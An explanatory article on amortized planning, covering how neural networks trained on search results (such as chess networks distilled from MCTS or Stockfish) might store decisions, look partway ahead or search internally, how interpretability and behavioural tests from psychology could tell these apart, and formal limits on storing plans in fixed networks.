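# Amortized planning: between explicit search and learned reflexes

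## Search, learned reflexes and amortized planning

Amortized planning is a way of getting planned behaviour from a machine that does little or no planning when it acts. A slow program searches through possible futures many times, and a neural network learns to reproduce the results. The network can then pick actions quickly on its own. To amortize a cost is to spread it out, and here the term refers to doing the computation for planning during training and using the results later. Most of the research concerns board games and puzzles, where the rules are exact and good search programs exist to learn from.

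Amortized planning bears on an old dispute over whether competent action requires a model of the world and deliberation about the consequences of each choice, or only well-tuned reactions to the present situation. A network trained on the results of a search does not fit either view neatly, because planning was used to train it but it may plan only a little, or not at all, when it acts.

### One chess position, three ways of choosing

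Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, use a puzzle in which White has one winning move: the knight goes to g6. Black's only response is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then slides a rook to h4 and gives checkmate. Those three moves are the position's principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. ("Move" means one player's turn throughout.)

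A program that uses explicit search starts by listing White's legal moves, about thirty in an average chess position. It tries each one on an internal board, then Black's replies, then White's answers to those. Searching every sequence of three moves would mean checking about 27,000 lines, so real programs skip most of them. In this position, one line ends in checkmate. The program gives that line the highest possible score, carries the score back to the line's first move, knight to g6, and plays that move because no alternative scores as well. All of this happens at decision time, outside any network.

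A learned reflex reaches the same move in fewer steps. During training, a knight jump accompanied some arrangement of knight, rook and enemy king often enough for the network to associate the two. Given the puzzle, the network outputs the jump without representing the pawn's capture or the rook on h4. Jenner and colleagues offer the knight fork (one knight attacking two pieces at once) as a case where this could work well, since forks are often good and can be recognized from their geometry alone. Unlike a lookup table, such a reflex can generalize to positions that never came up in training, which is necessary in chess because nearly every game soon reaches new positions.

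In amortized planning, a search program first works through millions of positions, and training then adjusts the network until its outputs resemble the program's choices. In the puzzle, the network produces the knight move at once, without searching through possible continuations. While doing so, it may represent a move or two still to come, such as the rook's arrival on h4, and use that representation in choosing the knight move. That would be a bounded form of look-ahead. If the network instead generated several lines internally, evaluated them and chose by comparing them, it would be doing internal search. That is a stronger claim and needs stronger evidence. Jenner and colleagues also keep the two apart. They looked for look-ahead along a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares lines.

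### Policies, values and models

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. A state is the situation at one moment, such as the position on a chess board and whose turn it is. A policy is a function that gives a probability for each action in a given state. A value is an estimate of how well things will turn out, either from a state, written V(s), or after taking an action in that state, written Q(s, a). An environment model predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and in chess the rules are a perfect model.

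A McGill University lecture, *Model-Based RL*, likens values to emotion and intuition, models to thinking, and policies to reflexes and habits. The comparison is useful, but it implies that a policy can't involve planning. A policy is defined only as a mapping from states to actions, and that definition doesn't limit the computation between them.

Traditional planning does need the model. *Planning with Expectation Models for Control* (2021) defines it as taking a model as input and producing or improving a policy. Tree search does this by applying the model repeatedly to build a tree of possible futures from the present state. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is the variant used with the best-studied chess networks. Each simulation starts at the present position and moves down the tree, favouring moves that a network's policy rates highly, that have turned out well so far, or that have had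 few visits. At the edge of the tree, the simulation adds a new position, takes the network's value for it and passes that value back up the path. After a few hundred simulations, the program plays the move it visited most.

The network that guides such a search could also play alone. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) notes that the network is fast but never checks its guess, while more simulations produce better actions but take longer. Computation used to choose an action, rather than to train the network, is called test-time compute, and a search can use as much of it as time allows.

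A network without search usually can't spend more computation on harder positions. Each run from input to output, called a forward pass, goes through the same number of layers whether the position is easy or hard. The policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which Jenner and colleagues studied, has 15 layers. Recurrent networks are an exception, because they feed their internal state back in and can run extra rounds. How much planning can fit into a computation of fixed length is partly a theoretical question.

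### The formal contrast

Direct optimization solves the problem of choice anew in every state s. It computes

a(s) = argmax over a of Q(s, a),

which is the action with the highest value. In the puzzle, Q(s, knight to g6) is a certain win and every other move falls short.

Amortized optimization replaces the repeated solving with one round of fitting. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, gives the general form: a family of related problems, each fixed by a context, and a model that learns to predict the solution from the context. When the problem is how to act, the context is the state and the solution is the best action. Let m(a | s) be the search's choice, expressed as a probability for each action, and π(a | s; θ) the network's, where θ stands for the network's parameters. Training looks for the θ that minimizes

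E over s ∼ p of D( m(· | s) ‖ π(· | s; θ) ).

Here p is a distribution over states, E is the average over p, and D is a divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the expert gives a single continuous action, such as the torque on a robot's joint, a squared distance can replace D. After training, θ stays fixed, and the agent acts by evaluating π.

Explicit search and a learned network can both choose a move by taking an argmax over Q, the estimated values of the available moves. They differ in how they compute Q. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the values that the chess engine Stockfish 16 assigns to moves. Their main player runs the network once for each legal move and plays the move with the highest predicted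 value. Stockfish computes a move's value by exploring what happens after it, whereas the network uses parameters that training has already fixed. With thirty candidate moves, finding the maximum is trivial, and nearly all the computation goes into evaluating them. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, describe this design as a one-ply value lookup, a ply being one player's turn. It still counts as searchless play because it builds no search tree when choosing a move.

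When the teacher is MCTS, its choice arrives as visit counts. Suppose, to make up some numbers, that in the puzzle the search spends 80% of its visits on the knight move, 15% on a quiet rook move and 5% on a pawn push. The usual way of fitting a network to such shares is to minimize the cross-entropy. As Miłosz and colleagues point out, this amounts to minimizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the search to the network,

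sum over a of m(a | s) · ln[ m(a | s) / π(a | s; θ) ],

because the two quantities differ only by the entropy of the target, and that doesn't depend on θ. A network that answers 60%, 30% and 10% has a divergence of about 0.09. One that answers 98%, 1% and 1% has a divergence of about 0.32, more than three times worse, although it is the likelier of the two to play the winning move.

This oddity arises because the objective rewards matching the search, which differs from playing well without one. Miłosz and colleagues identify two gaps between these goals. First, visit counts are a noisy proxy for the move most likely to win when no search will follow. Second, the training games came from a player that searched, whereas the network playing alone drifts into other positions, so p no longer matches the states in which it has to act. Amos makes a related point about regression onto known solutions,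 where a squared-distance loss can penalize two errors equally even when one harms the outcome far more.

Many systems fall between direct and amortized optimization. Amos calls a model "fully amortized" if it never uses the objective after training, and "semi-amortized" if it does, typically over several rounds of improvement. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go through self-play, combines the two differently. Its network proposes moves, its search checks them, and the network then trains on the search results.

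### When amortization pays

Over N decisions, an amortized system spends on average

C(train) / N + C(pass)

per decision, against C(search) for a system that searches every time. C(train) includes the searches that produced the training examples. The amortized system comes out ahead once N exceeds C(train) / (C(search) − C(pass)), provided that a pass is cheaper than a search in the first place.

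Running a trained network often takes far less computation than solving each problem from scratch. In Amos's example of statistical inference on images of handwritten digits, solving a batch of 1,024 problems from scratch took 8 seconds, while a trained network produced solutions of the same quality in 0.4 milliseconds. In chess, a search with 400 simulations, a setting Ruoss and colleagues used for comparison, requires up to 400 network evaluations, while a policy on its own requires one.

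Training can require an enormous amount of computation, though. Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds for each of about 15.3 billion pairs of position and move, which would take roughly 8,864 days if the searches ran one after another. At thirty legal moves per position, labelling one board took about 1.5 seconds. The network would therefore have to make some 510 million decisions to save as much computation as the labelling used, even if training and running the network took none. That figure is close to the dataset's roughly 530 million boards because, if every training example is a full search, the network has to make at least as many decisions as it had examples before it saves any computation.

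A forward pass can also be slow. Ruoss and colleagues call their models too slow to be practical and expect them to do poorly in computer tournaments that limit computation. They wanted to find out whether a network could approximate a complex search at all, not to save time. The formula also leaves out the quality of the choices, and in this case the two systems did not choose equally well. Distillation means training a network to reproduce the outputs of a slower or stronger system, and Ruoss and colleagues conclude that perfect distillation of Stockfish is still out of reach.

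### Where the skill came from and what the network does

The phrase "amortized planning" conflates two questions. One is whether the network learned from the results of a search. The other is how it picks a move, which could be by recalling a stored reaction, looking partway ahead, or searching internally.

Knowing that a network was trained to imitate search doesn't settle how it chooses moves, because the training objective depends only on outputs. Two networks could give identical probabilities in every position even if one solves the puzzle from the geometry of the knight and the king and the other does so by representing the rook on h4. Both would diverge from the search by the same amount, so the objective gives no direct reason to prefer either. It may still favor look-ahead indirectly, since training could move towards a little look-ahead if that reproduces the search's choices with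 fewer parameters than a large set of pattern rules, or generalizes better to new positions. It seems that only experiments can show how strong this effect is. The imitator also receives only the expert's actions. Amos warns that this kind of imitation, known as behavioral cloning, assumes no knowledge of the objective the expert was pursuing.

A network trained on the results of a strong search may still learn only reactions. The Leela network learned from MCTS games that an earlier model had produced, but it took separate experiments by Jenner and colleagues to show that it looks ahead in some positions. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network's look-ahead varies considerably from one position to the next. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned priors, meaning general preferences for some kinds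 of move over others, can override look-ahead within a single pass of a chess network of this kind.

A network may also learn to plan without a search to copy. The standard case is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid and one careless push can make the level unsolvable. The agent in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) had no explicit model of the game and no search, and it learned from reward alone. It received 10 points for completing a level and 1 for getting a box onto a target, and lost 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.01 at every step. Bush, Chung and colleagues later examined the internals of an agent of this design and concluded that it plans (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

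To claim this, they needed a definition of planning that doesn't assume an explicit model. By their definition, an agent plans if it forms plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. The definition doesn't depend on how the agent acquired this ability.

Usage in the literature is loose on this point. For Amos, nearly any learned policy amortizes a control problem, including one learned by trial and error, so the Sokoban agent would qualify. Ruoss and colleagues use "amortized planning" in their title to describe distilled search, which is where their policy came from, but they leave its mechanism open. They write that the policy cannot explicitly plan ahead, but also raise the possibility that transformers learn to unroll an iterative computation across their layers. Jenner and colleagues think the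 same network may have learned look-ahead or search internally.

The terms "trained on search" and "distilled" are clearer if they describe only a network's origin. That sense matters when asking how well a network plays once search is removed. Explaining a network's behaviour as "amortized planning" means claiming both that it was trained on search results and that it now runs a quick computation with at most bounded look-ahead. Formal limits and experiments on network internals bear on the second claim, which is about mechanism. The Sokoban agent had no search results to compress, so it is evidence only of what a network can learn to do.

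### Reading and altering a network's internals

Playing strength cannot show whether two networks that play alike use the same mechanism, so researchers have to examine the networks' activations, the numbers their layers compute. A probe is a small model trained to read one piece of information from these activations. For the puzzle, a researcher could run the chess network on the starting position and use a probe on its activations to predict where White's second move, the rook move, will land. If the probe reliably predicts h4 here and is also right on other puzzles, the activations contain that information, though the network might not use it. The probe might also have computed the answer itself, so researchers keep probes simple and, as Bush and colleagues did, train others on the raw board for comparison.

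Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information in its activations. The researcher runs the network on the puzzle, then on the same board with a piece added or removed so that the knight move no longer works. The researcher then runs the original puzzle again, but overwrites the activations at one place, such as those for the square h4 in a middle layer, with the ones from the altered board. If the probability of the knight move drops sharply, the choice depended on something in the overwritten activations.

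Ablation is a blunter method that removes or zeroes part of a network and measures how the output changes. In the puzzle, a researcher could cut the connection that carries information from h4, where the rook will land two moves later, to g6, where the knight has to go now. If the network relied only on how the current position looks, the cut should do little harm, unless the same connection also carries information about the current position.

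## Tests that could separate stored decisions, partial look-ahead and search

Learned reflexes, partial look-ahead and full search would choose the same move in most positions. To tell them apart, a researcher must either find situations where they would make different mistakes or change something inside the system and observe the effect. Psychologists have faced this problem with rats and people for decades. Several of their tests can also be used on networks, though some give much weaker evidence there.

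### What each account predicts

The predictions below are for systems that have finished training. "Partial look-ahead" means a network represents a few future moves and relies on stored values for later ones. Amortized planning has distinct predictions only in this form, because a network that learned from search but looks no moves ahead would behave like a learned reflex in every row.

| Test | Learned reflex | Partial look-ahead | Search, inside or outside a network |
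|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy as the required depth grows | Depends on familiarity; falls if deep problems are rarer in training | Holds for a few moves, then drops towards the level of a reflex | Holds up to the depth that the computation allows |
| Extra test-time compute | No benefit | Benefit stops once the short look-ahead is complete | Benefit continues on hard problems |
| Altering a represented future action | No such representation to alter | Present choice changes | Present choice changes if that line was in contention |
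| Evaluating and comparing several futures | Absent | Not needed, since one line can be enough | Making the best line look worse moves the choice to the runner-up |
| Changed rewards or rules, with no new practice at the decision itself | Old choice persists | Adapts if the change lies within the look-ahead, or if the stored values beyond it are up to date | Adapts once the model includes the change |
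| Transfer to larger problems | Works where familiar local patterns recur | Works until the solution needs a longer look-ahead | Works with enough extra computation |

Two of these results would be nearly decisive. A learned reflex by definition represents no future actions, so researchers can rule it out if they alter a network's representation of a future action and its present choice changes to suit the altered future. Showing that a network searches requires further evidence that it represents several futures at once and that its choice depends on how their values compare.

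Results from the other tests usually fit at least two of the three accounts. Accuracy that falls with depth fits all three. A benefit from extra computation fits both search and unfinished look-ahead. Transfer to larger problems can fit even a reflex. For example, a walker who keeps one hand on the wall can get out of a maze of any size, provided its walls all connect, without predicting what lies ahead. The test with changed rewards or rules looks more promising, and it has the longest history.

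### Devaluing a reward

In the standard version, a hungry rat learns to press a lever and then enter a food magazine for a pellet. The experimenter then removes the rat from the lever and makes the pellets less valuable, either by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by pairing them with illness. When the rat returns to the lever, no food arrives, so it can't learn during the test that pressing now leads to something unwanted. If it presses less, it must have connected the lever with that particular food and the food with its new value.

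Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explain the results with two controllers. One is a tree search, which computes the value of pressing the lever at decision time by chaining the predictions that pressing brings food to the magazine and that entering the magazine gets the food. The other stores a cached value for each action, such as Q = 1 for pressing, with no link to the food that produced it. Devaluation lowers the value that the tree search computes but leaves the cached value unchanged.

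Rats show both patterns. After moderate training they press a lever less for a devalued food, but after extensive training they keep pressing. If two actions earn different foods, though, rats stay sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. Magazine entry, which is one step closer to the food than pressing the lever, also stays sensitive, although in the experiment that Daw and colleagues plot, this effect was significant only when pooled over several groups of rats with and without lesions. Rats that have lost dopamine input to the dorsolateral striatum stay sensitive however long they train, while rats with lesions to the prelimbic part of the prefrontal cortex are insensitive even after moderate training.

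Daw and colleagues propose that the brain relies on whichever controller is less uncertain. Tree search makes better use of scarce experience, because one new fact immediately changes the value of every state that leads to it, but each step of the search adds some computational noise. Cached values take longer to spread back from the reward but add almost no noise when used. Search should therefore dominate early in training, close to the reward and in more complicated tasks, and their simulations reproduce this pattern. Daw and colleagues aimed for a qualitative match, not an exact fit to the rats' response rates.

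The rats' cached values came from rewards they had received, whereas in amortized planning the cached values would come from a search. The review *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) describes proposals that the brain does something similar, with the habit system learning partly from the planning system's computations. A devaluation test can't distinguish these two sources, because a stored value goes out of date in the same way wherever it came from.

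### Storing a forecast instead of a decision

A system can also store something other than actions or their values. The successor representation, a method from reinforcement learning, stores a forecast of the states that the agent will visit. Let P hold the probability of moving from each state to each other state under the agent's usual policy, and let γ be a discount factor that makes later visits count for less. The forecast is the matrix

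M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)^(-1),

in which each entry gives the expected discounted number of visits to one state when starting from another. If r lists the reward in each state, the values of all the states are

V = M r.

An agent that has stored M can therefore recompute V as soon as r changes, as *Reward Bases* points out, so it doesn't have to simulate anything.

A small maze has two doors. The left door leads through a corridor to room A, where the reward is 10, and the right door leads through another corridor to room B, where the reward is 1. With γ = 0.9, the left door's row of M contains 1 for the door itself, 0.9 for the left corridor, 0.81 for room A and 0 for everything else. The series stops at room A because reaching a room ends the episode. The left door is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and the right door 0.81 × 1 = 0.81, so every kind of agent goes left.

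Now someone empties room A. The agent discovers this by starting in the corridors, without going through the doors again. Its stored action values for the doors are still 8.1 and 0.81, so if it relies on them, it goes left and gets nothing. If it instead computes V = M r, the left door is worth 0.81 × 0 = 0, and the agent goes right.

The next test restores the original rewards and swaps the routes, so that the left corridor leads to room B and the right corridor to room A. The agent again starts in the corridors and learns where they lead. This corrects the corridors' rows of M, but the left door's row still includes an expected visit to room A. V = M r therefore gives 8.1 for the left door, and the agent goes left and receives a reward of 1. A search through the maze, one transition at a time, uses what the agent learned about the corridors and finds that the right door is now worth 8.1.

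Some changes in reward also make M give the wrong choice. Suppose the right corridor in the original maze also has a side room C, which was empty during training, so the agent learned never to go there. If C now holds a reward of 20, a search computes a value of 0.81 × 20 = 16.2 for the right door. M reflects the old policy and includes no expected visits to C, so V = M r still sends the agent left.

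Each cell gives the value of the left door, then the right door, and the resulting choice.

| Situation | Stored action values | V = M r with the old M | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original maze | 8.1, 0.81: left | 8.1, 0.81: left | 8.1, 0.81: left |
| Room A emptied | 8.1, 0.81: left (wrong) | 0, 0.81: right | 0, 0.81: right |
| Routes swapped | 8.1, 0.81: left (wrong) | 8.1, 0.81: left (wrong) | 0.81, 8.1: right |
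| Reward of 20 in room C | 8.1, 0.81: left (wrong) | 8.1, 0.81: left (wrong) | 8.1, 16.2: right |

The successor representation falls between storage and search. An agent that uses it makes long-range predictions in advance, but puts a value on them only when it has to choose. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017) concludes more generally that flexible, apparently planned choices may come from much the same computations as model-free learning, which stores values without a model of the environment. A variant closer to search recomputes the predictions, M, from a separately learned model of the transitions, and would pass the test with swapped routes.

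An agent with partial look-ahead, which looks one step past each door and then uses the stored value of the corridor, would pass all three tests, because starting it in the corridors has already corrected their stored values. To detect this, the experimenter would have to introduce the change further away, for instance by starting the agent inside the empty room A. The left corridor's stored value would then stay at 9, and the agent would go left. Passing a test of this kind is therefore weak evidence of search unless the change lies beyond the suspected look-ahead.

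### Changing rewards and routes for people

Momennejad and colleagues tested people on much the same problem in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017). *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024) describes the design. Participants first see two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. They then see shortened sequences that begin with the second picture. In one condition the two rewards are swapped, and in the other the third pictures are swapped, each keeping its original reward. Finally, participants say which of the two first pictures they would rather start from, without having seen either since the change.

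Stored values predict that people's preferences will stay the same whether the rewards or the routes change. A pure successor representation predicts a shift in preference only when the rewards change, and pure search predicts an equal shift in both conditions. Momennejad and colleagues found that people adjusted in both conditions, but more after a change in rewards than after a change in routes. This pattern fits none of the pure accounts, and the researchers concluded that people combine a stored forecast with some replanning.

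A planner would also show this unevenness if it learned about routes more slowly than about rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026) simulated such a planner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. The study also tested 130 low-risk drinkers on changes to rewards, routes and the best policy. In a maze study, *Adaptive integration of model-based and model-free strategies in human reinforcement learning* (2026), mixtures of planning and stored values explained people's choices better than successor models did. In *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025) still see plenty of evidence that people and animals use the successor representation, but write that how they acquire it is unknown.

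The two-step task, the most influential human test, has a similar weakness. A person chooses between two pictures. Each picture leads to a different second stage 70% of the time and to the other picture's usual stage 30% of the time. The second stages offer money with probabilities that drift slowly between 0.25 and 0.75. If a rare transition leads to a reward, a planner will tend to switch pictures, because the other picture leads to that stage more often. A learner that only stores values will repeat the rewarded choice.

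Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed by simulation that model-free strategies, or habits, can look like planning in some versions of the two-step task. One such strategy learns a rule like "when the money has recently been in the blue stage, choose the left picture", which requires no look-ahead. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021) dealt with this by occasionally reversing which transitions were common, so that no fixed rule of that kind stayed correct for long. Conversely, Kuperwajs and colleagues cite work arguing that apparent habits may come from planning with a wrong idea of the task. There may also be little reason to plan in this task, since planning did not improve accuracy in the simulations of *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016).

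### How far ahead people look

The two-step task is too short to reveal planning that stops partway. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, added a third stage to find out whether people look a few steps ahead and then fall back on stored values. They call this strategy "plan-until-habit". With a look-ahead of one step, it computes

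Q(s, a) = sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · [ R(s, a, s′) + γ · max over a′ of Q_habit(s′, a′) ],

where s′ is a possible next state, R is the immediate reward and Q_habit is a value cached from experience. A longer look-ahead applies the same step repeatedly before it turns to the cache. With no look-ahead, only habit remains, and in this task a look-ahead of two steps amounts to full planning.

Thirty people took part, half with 2 seconds for each response and half with 700 milliseconds. Each of two successive choices led to its usual next state with probability 0.7 and to a rarer one with probability 0.3. Only one of the four final states held a reward at any time, and it moved after about five trials on average. The strategies predict different first choices after a win. Someone acting from habit repeats the first choice. Someone planning fully aims for the rewarded final state again, so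 they repeat the first choice only if both transitions were common or both were rare. Someone using plan-until-habit aims for the same second-stage state, so they repeat the first choice if the first transition was common, whatever the second was.

In the models that best fit the first choices, both groups mixed full planning with plan-until-habit and didn't use pure habit. Time pressure shifted the mixture towards the shorter look-ahead. The raw choices showed this less clearly. After rewarded trials, plan-until-habit had a stronger effect in the hurried group (P = 0.034), but after unrewarded trials the groups didn't differ (P = 0.9). Each group had only 15 people, so sample size could explain this. The task does show why the stored values matter, however. The first stage never gave a reward, so a person who looked one step ahead and then stopped would have had no preference between the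 two options, but participants did have one.

This is probably the closest human parallel to amortized planning with limited look-ahead. It also resembles AlphaZero's search, which uses a network's value estimates at the edge of its search tree. Under this strategy, either a program or the network could carry out the few steps of look-ahead.

Board games allow much deeper planning. van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board, with about 1.2 × 10^16 possible unfinished positions. They modelled players as running a search that scores positions by simple features, extends the most promising line first, drops poor branches and sometimes overlooks a feature. They measured planning depth as the length of the principal variation in the fitted model's tree.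 In games between 40 people, the model predicted 40.8% of moves in positions it hadn't been fitted to.

Thirty people then played five sessions against computer opponents. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale used in chess from the first session to the last. The researchers attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights, offset by a loss of about 7 from slightly worse scoring of positions. Depth also increased with experience among 1,000 users of a mobile version.

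The absolute depths are less certain. The model estimated four to six moves, more than players reported and more than earlier studies found. Van Opheusden and colleagues note that later moves in the tree are only loosely planned, and that the estimates fall if the model stops searching once its choice is unlikely to change. Depth still rises with expertise after that adjustment. It also depends on who is playing and what the problem requires. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026) compares a model of an expert that searches about five moves deep with an "Intuitive Gamer" that searches less deeply. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025) used puzzles that required plans of one to eight steps. At every level, the planner that best matched people's first attempts had exactly the minimum depth required. A shallow plan on an easy problem therefore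 doesn't show that the person couldn't have looked further ahead.

Chess psychology has an older dispute similar to the question about networks. Some researchers credit experts' strength mainly to pattern recognition, others to deeper search. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe experiments that tried to impair search alone by making players hurry or count backwards, and this hurt experts more than novices. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, a commentary on the four-in-a-row study, still consider the question open and important. The study's results suggest that the two explanations may be compatible. Experts were better at remembering the features that the model uses to score positions, and van Opheusden and colleagues think that sharper recognition lets people evaluate more positions in the same time and so search deeper.

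### Where the tests go wrong for networks

The devaluation test works because the rat sees the same lever before and after the change, so it has to apply new information from memory to an old choice. A chess network usually gets everything it needs in its input. If a researcher removes a rook from the board, the network receives a different position and may well output a different move, but a learned reflex could do that too. Removing the rook therefore tests whether the network generalizes to a new position, not whether it replans.

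A closer equivalent would keep the input the same and change the value of pieces or outcomes, for example by counting stalemate as a win. A search program would play differently as soon as its rules or scoring were edited. In a fixed network, the old rules are implicit in the parameters, so there is usually nowhere to make that edit. The researcher could train the network further on positions just before a stalemate and then test it on much earlier ones, as with the agent that relearned the maze from the corridors. Success would be hard to interpret, because every position uses the same parameters, and training on late positions can alter early choices without any look-ahead. Failure would also be ambiguous, because a network might look several moves ahead under the old rules but have no way of taking in new ones.

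Failing on deep problems, such as chess puzzles with a distant mate, doesn't show that a system lacks search, because a program that searches three moves ahead also misses a checkmate in seven. A learned reflex can also produce a smooth decline in accuracy with depth if the test requires a whole sequence of correct moves. With 95% accuracy on each move and independent errors, it would complete 77% of five-move solutions and 60% of ten-move solutions. Scoring only the first move avoids this compounding of errors, but deeper puzzles may also be less common in training or have less obvious first moves. Stronger evidence of search would be a depth limit that increases when the system gets more computation, tested on equally familiar problems.

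Improvement with extra computation isn't conclusive evidence of planning either. The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues examined does better with more test-time compute, but they point out that something other than planning could explain this. Their case is stronger because they also found plans inside the agent, which emerged together with its ability to benefit from extra compute. A lack of improvement doesn't rule out planning. When van Opheusden and colleagues gave people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, estimated planning depth rose with the time available, but playing strength didn't. People also overlooked more features at the longest limit, which may have cancelled the benefit of looking further ahead.

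Researchers can inspect a network's activations directly, but a probe may find information that the network doesn't use. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the coming rhyme in language models that were completing couplets. In the largest models of three families, probes could read information about the rhyme from the activations at the end of the first line. Replacing those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme had almost no effect in two of the models, but in the third, Gemma-3-27B, it produced the substituted rhyme in up to 63% of completions. Of the three, only Gemma-3-27B relied on the rhyme information at that position.

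Interventions can also mislead. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish whether a component affects behaviour from what it computes. In their example, suddenly switching off a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts the birds' song by disturbing circuits downstream, yet the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Networks can also compensate for a removed component, which hides part of its contribution. So if patching changes a chess move, the patched activations mattered, but they might have encoded a threat in the present position and nothing about the future. Hu and colleagues recommend working out in advance what should change, and what should stay the same, if the component does the job that researchers suspect.

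### When does a network count as planning?

Bush and colleagues turned the three conditions in their definition (an agent forms plans, evaluates them and acts on them) into a procedure. The researcher first guesses which concepts a planner would need in the environment, such as the direction in which a box will next leave a square, and trains probes to find them. The researcher then follows these representations as the network computes, looking for plans that take shape and for bad plans that the network avoids or repairs. Finally, the researcher writes a different plan into the activations and checks whether the agent carries it out.

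Evaluation is the hardest condition to establish. A network that ends up with a good plan may have predicted the consequences of a bad one and rejected it, or it may never have produced the bad one. Seeing a plan change partway through is better evidence, though Bush and colleagues call their evidence of this kind qualitative and rely on interventions for firmer conclusions. Even a successful intervention on the plan mainly supports the third condition, because it shows that the agent follows the plan but gives less evidence of how the agent judged it. A stricter test would change only the predicted outcome of the represented actions and check whether the network abandons them.

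Amortized planning could meet all three conditions, because they set no minimum length for a plan and don't depend on how the network was trained. In the chess puzzle with the knight move to g6, a network would qualify if it represented the pawn's capture and the rook's arrival on h4, predicted that the line ends in mate, and played the knight move for that reason. If it represented the rook's arrival but preferred the knight move only because similar jumps had worked before, it would have a plan without an evaluation. A distilled network with no look-ahead would fail every condition, however well it played. So only some of the systems that "amortized planning" covers plan in this sense.

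Meeting the conditions wouldn't show that a network searches, because an agent can form a single plan, check it and act on it without comparing it with others. Researchers can test for a comparison if they find two lines of play in the network's activations, with represented values of, say, 0.8 and 0.5. If the network chooses by comparing them, lowering the higher value to 0.6 should leave the move unchanged, but lowering it to 0.4 should switch the network to the other line. Raising the lower value to 0.9 while leaving the other at 0.8 should also cause a switch. If only changes to the preferred line have any effect, the network is more likely checking one plan against a fixed standard.

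## Formal limits on storing a plan in a fixed network

Some limits on amortized planning follow from mathematics alone. A trained network may be too small to store a good action for every situation, or too shallow to work one out in a single forward pass. AI researchers argued about the size limit in 1989. The results on depth came much later and matter more.

### Universal plans and their critics

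Planning programs of the 1980s typically worked out a sequence of actions and then executed it, which can fail if the world changes partway through. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, Schoppers (1987) proposed giving a robot a reaction to every situation. A planner compiles the reactions in advance, and the robot uses whichever one fits its current situation. In Schoppers's example, a baby wanders among the blocks that a robot is stacking and sometimes knocks them over. The robot looks up its reaction to the new arrangement and continues without replanning. Amortized planning is similar, but it fits a network to examples instead of having a planner write out a decision tree.

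*Universal Planning* (Ginsberg, 1989) argued against universal plans. It appeared in the Winter 1989 issue of *AI Magazine* with two replies and Ginsberg's answer to them. Ginsberg objected that the table of reactions grows exponentially with the complexity of the domain, even ignoring the computation needed to build it. To spell "fruitcake" with nine lettered blocks, a universal plan must cover more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements. In chess, it needs a response to every move the opponent might make, including foolish ones, and moving one piece by one square can completely change the right response. A human player can ignore most of these possibilities and think again if one comes up. Ginsberg concluded that an agent in a complicated world must do some inference when it acts.

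### The counting argument

Ginsberg's proof compares the number of possible plans with the number of small circuits. In the simplest version, a robot has n yes-or-no sensors and decides only whether to act. A plan specifies whether to act for each of the 2^n possible sensor readings, so there are 2^(2^n) possible plans, or 256 with three sensors.

Now take circuits of s logic gates with two inputs each. A gate has four possible input combinations and outputs 0 or 1 for each, which makes 16 types of gate. Each input comes from one of the n sensors or one of the s gates. There are therefore at most about

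(16(s + n)²)^s

circuits. Each circuit computes one plan, so covering all the plans requires this number to reach 2^(2^n). Taking logarithms gives

s · [4 + 2 log₂(s + n)] ≥ 2^n.

For n = 20 sensors, the circuit size s is about 31,000, and for n = 40 it is about 15 billion. In general, s is on the order of 2^n/n, so each extra sensor nearly doubles the size of the circuit.

These figures hold for almost all plans. With 20 sensors and 30,000 gates, the available circuits can implement fewer than one plan in 2^36,000. Even if the circuit may give the wrong answer for a tenth of the readings, most plans still need around 17,000 gates.

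The argument is correct, but it applies to typical functions, whose tables look as if each row had been filled in by a coin toss. Functions that people care about usually follow some rule, and the rule can be tiny. For example, the function that outputs yes when an odd number of 40 sensors are on has a table of about a trillion rows, and flipping any one sensor always changes the output, yet 39 gates can compute it. So a compact chess player isn't ruled out just because neighbouring positions call for different moves. Four bits are enough to record what stands on a square, so a chess board takes 256 bits, and a typical function of 256 bits needs around 10^74 gates, more than any network could hold. Networks can nevertheless play good chess without search, because good moves follow from the rules of the game.

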